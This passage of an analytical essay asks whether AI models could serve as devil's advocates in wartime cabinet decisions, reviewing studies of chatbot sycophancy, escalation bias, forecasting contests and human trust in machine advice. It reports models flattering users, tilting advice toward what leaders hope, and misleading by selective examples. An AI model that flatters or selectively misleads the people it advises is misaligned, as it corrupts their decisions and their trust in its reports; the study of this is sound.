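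The known answer is the hardest feature of these experiments to carry over to cabinet decisions. A hidden-profile task guarantees that the group has the facts it needs and that they point to one option. Some questions about war come close to this, such as whether a factory still stores its engines on site, which somebody in the government may know. The experiments give fair grounds for using an AI to bring such facts together. They help much less with deciding whether the aim is worth the deaths, or with working out what an enemy leader intends, since the crucial fact may exist only in that leader's head. Pooling information can even mislead a group. Before the invasion of Iraq, a group that shared everything in its files would have shared the invented story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories.

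The participants all also gained from finding the right answer, so nobody had a reason to hide anything. A department that wants a war, or wants to avoid one, may deliberately withhold an awkward fact, and a polite nudge from a language model is unlikely to make it disclose that fact.

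## Can a language model disagree independently and well?

Those experiments mostly measured how people reacted to an AI's objections, and few checked whether the objections were good. To give a president good objections, a model needs two abilities. It has to object when a plan is bad and hold back when it is sound, whatever the president hopes to hear. It also has to interpret the evidence well. A model can have one ability without the other. An excellent forecaster may still adjust its answers to suit the person asking, and a model that contradicts everyone may not understand the country in question.

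### Why models agree with their users

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training can reward agreement. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second program learns to predict those choices and scores the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to raise its scores. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher, and over many thousands of comparisons the model learns to agree. Jason Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on why people choose agreeable chatbots, supports this account with Anthropic's 2023 research and OpenAI's May 2025 review of GPT-4o.

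As its title suggests, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the explanation that people's ratings cause sycophancy. It measures sycophancy at successive stages of training to find its source. If ratings are the cause, a government agency could retrain a model on better ones; otherwise, it would have to find the source and work around it.

Researchers count different things as sycophancy. One test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Another measures how often its opinions on politics or philosophy match the user's stated views, and a third checks for replies that go too far to protect the user's self-image. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter version of the pushback test. It includes only questions that a model answers correctly even after researchers swap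 the order of the options, then reports the share on which a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. In all three models it tested, this share was higher when the user gave the opinion over several rounds. A leader who questions a chatbot for hours, as Trump reportedly did with Grok, has many rounds in which to state an opinion.

Recent models still flatter their users. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Science* that models asked for personal advice approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. After discussing a real quarrel with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right.

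The slant can also be hard to notice. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users asked it the same election questions just before the November 2026 midterms, with its memory of their past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift, though the figures are preliminary. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and the auditors found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so an aide checking a briefing for flattery would probably have found none. *AI Pandering*, which tested a chatbot with invented users of different politics, found that pandering began quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

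*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the best reason to worry less about sycophancy. The study gave 1,500 people decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or whether to share it. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked the decision over with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when it supported the person's leaning, and overall it gave 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. They also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the AI to push people further apart.

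Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering AI mentions things people had overlooked, and this outweighs the flattery. A version told to flatter more had a weaker effect, but it still did not drive people further apart than having no AI. This is encouraging for a leader who would otherwise consult nobody. Most presidents have advisers, though, and a flattering AI would compete with them. Also, nobody in the experiment had spent months defending a plan.

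Language models don't seem to be getting steadily more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend, and their participants liked the extra-flattering version less. In an experiment by Hall and Hart that Lee describes, the 438 participants preferred a chatbot that agreed with them about a relationship problem to one that challenged them, although they felt they had learned more from the challenger. But an ordinary chatbot had almost the same effect as the agreeable one. Both studies' results can be true if ordinary chatbots already flatter people about as much as people like.

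### An adviser that aims to please

Yarhi-Milo's warning that AI could hand leaders back their own assumptions raises the question of whether a leader could simply allow for the flattery. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued in August, use a mathematical model to show why that would only partly work. They had citizens with political questions in mind, but the reasoning fits a president too:

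1. The AI knows more than the person about something that affects a decision.
2. It has two aims, to be accurate and to make the person feel that things are going well.
3. The person would like some answers to be true, so the AI tilts its message towards them.
4. Someone who underestimates the tilt mistakes it for information.
5. Someone who expects the tilt can correct for the predictable part. But the message now responds less to the facts, so even this person learns less from it.

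A simplified example shows how step 5 works. Suppose an enemy will either give in after a week of bombing or fight on. The president thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and hopes the enemy will give in. The AI has information that shows which will happen. If the enemy will give in, the AI always reports that. If the enemy will fight on, the AI reports that 60 percent of the time and reports "give in" the other 40 percent.

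A trusting president who hears "give in" becomes certain of it. A shrewd president who knows the AI's habits calculates the chance as 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71 percent. This estimate is correct, and averaged over everything the AI might say, the shrewd president is no more hopeful than before. But an honest AI would have revealed the truth every time. With this one, a president who acts on the likelier outcome will be wrong in one case out of five, and knowing about the AI's flattery doesn't lower that rate.

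Egorov and Sonin add that shrewdness can backfire, because a more sophisticated listener interprets the messages better but may receive worse ones.

Economists have known a related result since 1982, when Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an adviser with a known bias can credibly give only vague advice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses their theory to test the honesty of language models, calculates how vague. Applied to war, the adviser might know a plan's true chance of success but want the president to act as if the chance were a few points higher. If the president starts out thinking every chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the results are:

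| Points the adviser would like to add | Most grades it can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure |
| 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 |

With a bias of 12 points, the adviser can credibly say only whether the chance is above or below 26 percent. If it used finer grades, it would sometimes gain by reporting the next grade up, so the president would have no reason to believe its reports.

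Real chatbots are less consistent than these imaginary advisers, which makes their bias harder to correct for. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who suspect flattery but don't know how much there is. These users quickly detect blatant flattery and stop trusting the chatbot, but they can still come to believe something false while talking to a chatbot whose flattery is less obvious.

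An AI can also mislead a leader without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical user can grow confident in a wrong idea if the AI selects examples that support it and the user takes them for a fair sample. For example, an AI could give a president who thinks an enemy army is collapsing ten accurate reports of desertion and none about the units that stayed.

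Egorov and Sonin found that the distortion matters most when a person's hopes and beliefs conflict. The AI has little reason to tilt its answers for a president who wants and expects a quick victory, and more reason for one who wants to attack but suspects that the war will drag on. Egorov says people with such conflicts are "probably most likely to reach out to AI" in Kellogg Insight's account of the research, *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026).

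They also show how to measure the problem without knowing the truth, by varying what people say they want separately from what they say they believe. Staff who already vary a note about the president's wishes could also vary whether the note says the president expects a short or long war, which makes four versions. A president's belief about the war may contain information that an adviser should use, but a wish contains none, so only a forecast that changes with the wish is suspect.

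### Why an order to object does not cure this

Telling a model to disagree changes its behavior. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the replies that affirmed users' delusions by 73.8 percent. But the simulation was designed so that those users were wrong, and a model instructed to object to a president will also do so when the president is right.

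Suppose 30 percent of the plans that reach a president have a serious flaw. A model ordered to object criticizes every plan, so after reading its objection the president should still put the chance of a flaw at 30 percent. A model free to agree might object to 80 percent of the flawed plans and 20 percent of the sound ones. Its objection would raise the chance of a flaw to 63 percent, and its approval would lower it to about 10 percent.

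When a model is ordered to object, staff can still check whether its argument is good, but they learn nothing from the fact that it objected, much as Team B's one-sided verdict revealed little. Checking takes time, and a fluent model can make a weak case sound nearly as good as a strong one.

Training a model to be bolder might make it disagree too much. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) reviews theories of advisers who want to look expert. In many of these theories, the adviser leans towards what the listener already thinks, but in some the adviser leans away from it. A developer who rewarded striking objections could end up with a model that exaggerates them. A fair test therefore has to count both the times the model gives in to a president who is wrong and the times it contradicts one who is right.

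### Blind assessments, debates and rival developers

A blind second assessment is the most direct way to deal with sycophancy. Before the president takes a position, staff switch off the model's memory, give it the raw reports, and ask it to predict what will happen and estimate how likely that is. They file the answer and later compare it with the official assessment. The ChatGPT audit supports switching memory off, though the slant it found was small.

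*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives another reason for the president to form a view before reading the AI's. In its theory, early AI advice leads to worse choices in some decisions because it changes how much research people then do themselves.

In practice, a model cannot be kept completely blind to the president's preference. Any model trained on recent news has read a good deal about what the president wants, and padded option papers reveal which option their authors prefer. Raw reports reveal less. Even a model that is independent of the president can be misled by the same documents that mislead the analysts.

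Two models could instead argue opposite sides before a judge. Unlike a pair of one-sided briefs, a debate requires each side to answer the other. A model arguing against Claude's memo on Iran, for example, would have had good reason to point out that the Strait of Hormuz stayed open in June 2025, and Claude would have had to reply.

The value of a debate between models depends on the judge. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* analyzes a listener who compares two speakers, and applies the analysis to training chatbots, which it treats as seeking the user's approval. If the president judges the debate and already favors one option, two such models may both say what the president wants to hear. Giving each a fixed side prevents the worst of this, but the president may still be too easily persuaded by the side arguing for that option. A better judge would be an official who has no stake in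 the plan and can look up the evidence each side cites.

Forecasting contests offer some evidence on whether combining models from different developers reduces errors. In a spring 2026 contest, the website Metaculus compared teams of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. The best single AI finished 4.5 points per question behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten AI systems finished about 2 points behind. That gap could be due to chance, and the contest compared whole forecasting systems rather than developers. Adding more systems eventually made the forecasts worse because the weaker ones diluted the good ones, so a cabinet would need a few strong models rather than many.

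Using models from different developers gives much less protection against a bias that the models share. The 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked were, on average, about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment. If models from four companies are all biased towards the president's view, their agreement is weak evidence that the president is right.

These arrangements work better together. Models from two developers could each make a blind assessment. If either assessment differs from the official one on a point that would change the decision, staff could stage a debate on that point alone. This would spare the president routine objections, and any objection raised would have been prompted by something in the file.

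### A lean towards escalation

Even a model that ignores the president's wishes may have a bias of its own. The best-known test for such bias in foreign policy is CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, who also co-wrote the CSIS plan for AI in the National Security Council. It compared the recommendations of different language models, using 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs designed by international relations scholars.

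In crises, some widely used models favored escalation markedly more than others. Every model was more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. On questions about cooperation, all the models strongly preferred working with other countries, particularly when advising the United States and Britain.

The difference between countries could mislead a cabinet whose staff ask a model to play Russia and treat its choices as a guide to what Russia will do. If the model recommends restraint to Russia where it would recommend force to the United States, the cabinet may underestimate the danger of a Russian response. Consulting several models wouldn't fix this, since they all leaned the same way.

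A model's tendency to escalate is not necessarily a mistake, because some crises call for force and an invented scenario has no outcome to check a recommendation against. The benchmark shows whether a model leans toward escalation or restraint. This helps in choosing a devil's advocate, since a cabinet eager for war gets little from a critic that also favors escalation.

CSIS published these findings in early 2025, and several generations of models have come out since, so they are poor evidence about the systems governments are adopting now. A newer model might lean less or lean the other way. CSIS recommends routine testing, and an agency could run the same scenarios on each new model before using it on cabinet papers.

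### How well AI forecasts

Forecasts are a better measure of judgment than recommendations because they can be right or wrong. Metaculus runs regular contests in which AI systems, called bots, and ten professional forecasters estimate the probability of events over the next few months. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another.

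Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Contest | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result was a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the two teams were equally good. If they were, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The spring data were consistent with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the bots. Individual professionals still do very well, but the number who beat every bot fell from nine of the ten in spring to four in summer.

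Another long-running comparison gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which provides human forecasts to clients, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, saying that AI had not matched its forecasters in a small sample of client work. It also cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus, but those had almost vanished by spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that the best language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he and Good Judgment both have a commercial interest in the answer, but the scores support his view.

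The contests are good evidence that AI can weigh conflicting news reports, judge how often similar events happen and state its uncertainty as a number. This is much of what Woolley and McConnell wanted from their Chief Skeptic. The contests are much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a standard contest question doesn't mention which answer anyone hopes for. A winning bot could still lean toward the answer a president says they want.

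### From public questions to an enemy's intentions

Good Judgment is right that Metaculus's questions are short-term, which limits what we can conclude from the scores. An enemy's intentions are also harder to judge than Tesla's deliveries, because an enemy planning a surprise attack will hide its preparations and may plant false reports. The evidence can be harder to check too, since a secret file may depend on a single informant whose honesty nobody can test, while a bot can usually check a news story against dozens of others.

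Forecasts of intentions are also hard to score, because an enemy leader may not have decided yet, or may decide to attack and then put it off, as Sadat did in May 1973. Staff would have to score forecasts of actions instead, such as whether Hamas's battalions would rehearse again that month.

Favoring the status quo is the habit that helps most in a forecasting contest, but it may be dangerous in cabinet decisions on crisis and war. The written prompt for Metaculus's own bots states that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Israeli intelligence reasoned similarly about Hamas in 2023. The prompt also requires the bots to describe, before their final answer, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen, which would be useful in any cabinet.

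Average scores barely penalize this habit. Suppose bots in a contest had forecast every month for ten years whether Hamas would invade Israel that month, and the answer had been no 119 times and then yes. A bot that said 1 percent every time would have an average Brier score of about 0.008, where zero is perfect. One that said 1 percent until the final month and then 40 percent would score about 0.003. Both scores are excellent, and the difference would be negligible once averaged with hundreds of other questions, even though only the second bot would have given Israel a warning.

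An agency choosing a model should therefore check how the model's forecasts changed before the few events that surprised people, as well as its average score. To rule out hindsight, the agency could ask the model questions about its own secret reports whose answers aren't yet known, such as whether a particular brigade will leave its barracks by Friday, and have human analysts answer them from the same file. Within a year or two, the agency would know whether the model forecasts as well from secret evidence as from the news. Learning whether it can predict a war would take far longer because wars are so rare.

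## Do leaders heed a machine's dissent more or less than a person's?

Nobody seems to have measured whether heads of government give a machine's objection more or less weight than a person's. They don't take part in experiments, and the stories about leaders consulting chatbots come mostly from unnamed aides. The evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from records of how human advisers influenced American presidents and from experiments in which cadets, officers, managers and members of the public took advice from people or machines.

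### How much human advisers move presidents

Human advisers set the standard a machine would have to meet. To estimate their influence, a team of political scientists collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings that American presidents attended between 1947 and 1988. Most of the meetings were informal sessions outside the National Security Council. The records contain more than 100,000 statements by 1,134 people.

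The team wanted to know whether hawks, people inclined to favor force, push decisions towards conflict. Judging who was a hawk from what people said in the meetings would have been circular, so they used biographies instead:

1. Surveys of the American foreign policy elite had asked for views on force and containing communism, and had also recorded each person's party, education, military service and so on.
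2. The team trained a statistical model to predict hawkishness from that background.
3. They applied it to everyone who had spoken in the meetings.
4. For each meeting they averaged the advisers' scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more.
5. They compared these averages with 950 decisions about adversaries, which ranged from threats and troop movements to offers of aid.

Going from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of decisions for conflict. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions, though eight presidents are too few to settle that. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' statements sought information or opinions, and people disagreed in 64 percent of the meetings. This is some evidence against the view that leaders have usually made up their minds before anyone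 objects.

Advisers did not attend these meetings at random, and a president leaning towards force may have invited more hawks. The team allowed for the agenda, recent conflicts and which president was in office. They also found a similar pattern when they looked only at who held the top posts each month. So advisers probably influence decisions, but the tripling is the difference between the two most extreme groups in four decades.

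The estimate also covers the balance of a whole group, not the effect of one objector. George Ball argued against escalation in Vietnam in the middle of this period, but the escalation went ahead. An AI devil's advocate would also be a lone objector. It could easily produce more words than everyone else in the room, but talkative advisers had influence only because someone listened to them.

The team expects its findings to hold where advisers can disagree without fear of punishment and the leader is at least somewhat open to advice. After the removal of the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, American officials could reasonably doubt that disagreeing is safe.

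### Identifying aircraft with human and machine help

Experimenters can compare human and machine advice more directly by giving people the same advice and changing only the description of its source. They look for two opposite errors, trusting a machine too much (automation bias) and trusting it too little (algorithm aversion). Automation bias contributed to two accidents with American Patriot missiles that killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on faults in the automated system and partly on the military's habit of relying on its automatic settings. As an example of algorithm aversion, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane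 correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at ten aircraft for a few seconds apiece and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

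When the adviser had been extensively tested, people changed their answers most often for a human, but when the adviser was still being tested, they changed them more often for an AI than for a human.

People's willingness to follow the AI also depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
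| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. The rise and fall in how often people changed their answers fits this, but the figures count every change, whether the AI was right or wrong. The best-informed people changed their answers less than anyone else, including those who knew nothing, which could reflect good judgment or aversion to AI. This group was also very small, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

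If the curve applied to leaders, a leader who uses a chatbot regularly but has never looked closely at its mistakes would be the easiest to sway. This is speculative, and the survey dates from 2022, before most people had used anything like today's models.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison they took 702 people from the earlier survey who were also under 26 and had been to university. The table gives each outcome as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice:

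| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were already better at the task, so they had less reason to take anyone's advice. But after adjusting for that and other differences, Kahn and colleagues still estimate that cadets followed about 8 percent of the wrong advice they received, compared with 18 percent for the public.

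The aversion figures look much more alarming, and they are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, so it seems to include many in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. It therefore doesn't show that future officers reject nearly half of a machine's good advice.

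Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 percent against 6.1). If ministers behaved like these cadets, they would give a machine's objection about as much weight as a person's, and evidence that the adviser had been right before would matter more than whether it was a machine or a person.

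### Officers, officials and executives

People may become warier of machines when lives depend on the answer. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of an AI system that helps choose military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and made people weigh the recommendations more carefully.

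This aversion tends to make an officer hold fire when a machine recommends a strike, but in a cabinet it could make a strike more likely, because a president who distrusts a machine's warning against a strike will tend to go ahead. The result on explanations applies more readily to cabinets. It suggests that an AI devil's advocate should attach the reports behind each objection so that readers can check it themselves.

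In experiments described in Christopher Whyte's *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), security professionals faced simulated crises. They became wary and less assertive when AI was shaping events, but not when it only gave human analysts limited help. Training affected how strongly they reacted. The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, says almost 700 people from America and Europe took part, although Whyte's own summary places them across the United States. The AI was reportedly behind an attack. The professionals hesitated and doubted their abilities more when facing a fully AI-driven threat than when facing human hackers, even hackers with AI help.

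People's fear of an AI attacker is weak evidence of how much they would trust an AI adviser. But Whyte also found that the caution disappeared among people who thought AI could fully replace them at work, and that education increased prudence less in this group. A leader with that much faith in AI might be just as incautious with its advice.

Whyte's *Bolts from the blue* came closer to the cabinet's situation. It compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid and with AI in charge. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, military and policy professionals hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis when it was only an aid. A devil's advocate would be an aid, so it might not unsettle a cabinet, which would be partly a drawback because its purpose is to unsettle people.

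*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in decisions at this level. The officers read descriptions of systems with different features. They trusted AI more if its purpose was not lethal, if it was precise, if humans kept some control and if there was outside oversight, particularly international oversight. A program that only writes objections has no lethal purpose and leaves humans in control, but it is hard to imagine a cabinet accepting international oversight of its secret deliberations.

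However, people can trust an adviser without doing anything differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, differences small enough to be due to chance.

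The human and AI advisers each openly challenged people in at most 3 percent of these conversations, so the experiment can't show how people react to dissent. But it does show that a machine's dissent can disappear in conversation, so that people never hear it. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the AI directly, it gave the charity the full £97 all 20 times. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was less than £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. A president who chats with a model, instead of reading an assessment it wrote beforehand, might never learn that it would have answered differently if asked directly.

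Of the people tested in these experiments, executives are probably the most like cabinet members. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident and made worse forecasts, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and made better ones.

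Everyone was forecasting the same share, so the accuracy result depends on what one price happened to do. The rise in optimism doesn't depend on that price, and it is worrying for anyone who hopes that consulting a machine will make a leader more cautious. But the executives were using ChatGPT for advice, and nobody had told it to look for reasons the price might fall.

### When the advice contradicts a settled view

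A devil's advocate matters most to people who are already sure. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found that such people were easier to move than those who were less sure, though one would expect them to be harder. They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each one was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates.

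When the AI contradicted them, people who had been nearly certain changed their judgments more than people who had been unsure. When it agreed with them, they hardly changed their judgments. This happened whether or not the experimenters had told them how accurate the AI was.

Bayes' rule predicts a different result. Suppose the AI is four times as likely to say "under 21" when that is true as when it is false. Someone who thought "over 21" was 50 percent likely should then drop to 20 percent, a fall of 30 points. Someone who thought it was 95 percent likely should drop only to about 83 percent, a fall of 12. The participants seem to have treated a direct contradiction as a sign that they had missed something.

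That is encouraging for machine dissent and fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that talking to an AI tends to move people away from their first leaning. But the participants were judging a stranger's age from a photograph, so their careers didn't depend on the answer and they could change their minds without embarrassment. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison.

Expertise seems to make people more stubborn. Kovach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's reading of X-rays compared with their own. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who did better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers afterwards. A general who has planned air campaigns for thirty years is more like the radiologists than like someone guessing ages, and may also give an AI's dissent too little weight.

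### Why an objection differs from other advice

In most of these experiments, the adviser gave an opinion whenever asked, whether it agreed or disagreed. In a cabinet, dissent is informative partly because it is unusual. When a loyal official who rarely objects opposes a plan, the president learns something from the opposition itself, even before hearing the reasons.

Suppose the prevailing view in a cabinet is wrong 10 percent of the time. The table uses invented rates to show how much an objection should change the president's mind, leaving aside the argument itself:

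| Objector | Objects when the view is wrong | Objects when the view is right | Chance the view is wrong after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selective person | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| A machine told always to object | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A machine free to agree, but less selective | 60% | 30% | 18% |

If 10 of 100 decisions are wrong, the person objects to 6 of those and to 9 of the 90 right ones, so 6 of the person's 15 objections, or 40 percent, are justified. The less selective machine objects to the same 6 wrong decisions but also to 27 right ones, so only 6 of its 33 objections, or about 18 percent, are justified.

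A president who gives the less selective machine's objection less than half the weight of the person's is therefore right to do so, and is not showing algorithm aversion. This makes cases where people ignored a machine hard to interpret. The seniors in the Korean groups who dismissed the AI's objections, for example, may have been prejudiced against it, or may have noticed that it objected all the time.

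The comparison changes if the person is frightened. Suppose fear makes the official speak up only a fifth as often, in 12 percent of the wrong cases and 2 percent of the right ones. When this official objects, the chance that the view is wrong still rises to 40 percent, because fear has cut good and bad objections by the same proportion. But the president now hears objections to only 12 of every 100 wrong decisions, instead of 60. The official's silence also becomes nearly worthless as evidence, since it lowers the chance that the view is wrong only from 10 percent to 9, compared with about 5 when the selective person says nothing.

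In a government like that, the less selective machine would be worth having. Each of its warnings would be weaker evidence of a mistake, but it would object to 60 of every 100 wrong decisions. Its objections would work best as a prompt to re-examine the plan, since a president who cancelled every plan it objected to would cancel 27 good ones for every 6 bad ones.

A president won't know any of these rates for a new machine. With human advisers, he has at least an impression, built up over years, of who objects to everything, and he knows which way each of them leans. An objection to war from a known hawk is more surprising than one from a dove, and so more informative, though in the American meeting records advisers mostly took the positions expected of them. Likewise, if testing had shown that a model favored escalation, its objection to an air strike would deserve extra attention.

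### Judging the argument instead of the source

A machine's objection can still be checked, and may be correct, even if the machine would have objected to any plan. If it warns that the engines have left the factory the president wants to bomb, someone can find out where the engines are.

Checking objections can even restore the information lost when a machine objects to everything. Suppose staff investigate every objection the machine raises. They confirm a serious problem in 60 percent of the cases where the prevailing view is wrong, and think they have found one in 10 percent of the cases where it is right. A confirmed objection then raises the chance that the prevailing view is wrong to 40 percent, just as the selective person's objection did, but staff must carry out 100 investigations instead of 15.

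Some of the evidence supports this reply. The Israeli personnel were less averse to the AI when they could see explanations, and the West Point cadets cared more about testing than about whether a human was advising them. But Nemeth found that the same words work better from someone who means them, which is evidence against the reply. The source probably matters least when a reader can verify the objection quickly, as with the engines, and most when the objection is a judgment.

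Many objections to war are judgments that can't be proved in a week, such as the 2023 warnings about Hamas's motives or a forecast that an enemy will fight on after losing its leader. A president therefore has to decide whose judgment to trust. He may also lack the time or knowledge to weigh the argument himself, and so hand it to the officials whose plan it attacks.

Readers may not know whether a person or a machine wrote the argument in front of them. Maier and colleagues promised participants that there was no deception, but only 64 percent of those advised by a person believed that their adviser was a person. Officials increasingly draft with AI, so a president may come to suspect that AI wrote a heartfelt memo from the secretary of state. If he gives mach
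 arguments less weight, he would then discount memos from people as well. An official who wants an objection to be accepted as their own may have to make it in person.

### Rules that would compel attention

A government could require somebody to deal with each objection instead of relying on the leader's willingness to listen. The simplest rule would be a duty to answer in writing, like the one Gerber wants for military planners. A named official would also have to say what evidence would change the answer.

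The rule is attractive mainly because it could influence people below the president. A planner who has to explain where the engines are may discover that nobody knows, and fix the plan before the president sees it. But the rule could fail in several ways.

The answers could become a formality. A planner could meet the requirement for a written answer with "We considered this and judged it unlikely," or use a language model to produce a more impressive version in a minute. Someone outside the planning department would need the authority to send bad answers back, and would need the president's support to use it, as George's custodian did.

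A model could also raise too many objections. It can find forty things wrong with any plan, and an official who has to answer all forty will answer them badly. A limit of three would help, but it might exclude the fatal flaw. Whoever chose the three would have a good deal of power, so the plan's sponsors shouldn't be the ones to choose.

In a crisis, officials would ask for an exemption from the rule. Some would deserve it, because a missile defense commander has no time to write at length. But once the exemption existed, people could use it for any decision they wanted to hurry. Requiring only two sentences within an hour would be safer than dropping the rule.

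It would also be odd to require answers only to a machine's objections. If the software's objections had to be answered and a general's didn't, officials would learn to feed their doubts to the software. That might help those who are afraid to object openly, but it would hide whether anyone with experience shared the doubt. A better rule would cover people's objections on the same terms and show the president which objections originated with a person.

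Nobody knows how selective the machine is, and a published score would address that. The score would have to show how often the machine objected to plans that later worked and how often it objected to plans that failed, because the calculation uses those two rates and an average forecasting score would not reveal them. Access would have to be limited to the cabinet and perhaps a legislative committee, since an enemy would like to know which warnings a government takes seriously.

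The cadets' response to a single phrase about testing suggests that people would pay attention to a score. But if the president calls off a strike because the model warned that it would fail, nobody will know whether it would have. The score would then come mostly from warnings that the president rejected, which may be the less convincing ones. Scoring the smaller claims inside an objection, such as whether the engines had moved, would avoid some of this problem.

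Scores also go out of date. Developers replace their models so often that by the time a model had a respectable record on a few hundred questions, the government would probably be using its successor. The agency could test the new model on the old questions, but that model might have learned the answers in training. The agency that owned the model would also be tempted to publish only the flattering results.

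Leaders might rely too heavily on a machine with a very good score. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A cabinet that had seen the machine proved right twenty times might stop checking its objections, or take the absence of one as clearance to go to war. Printing the model's worst errors next to its score could help a little.

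A law could require written objections and answers and let a legislature see them later, but nobody can force a president to read them before giving the order.

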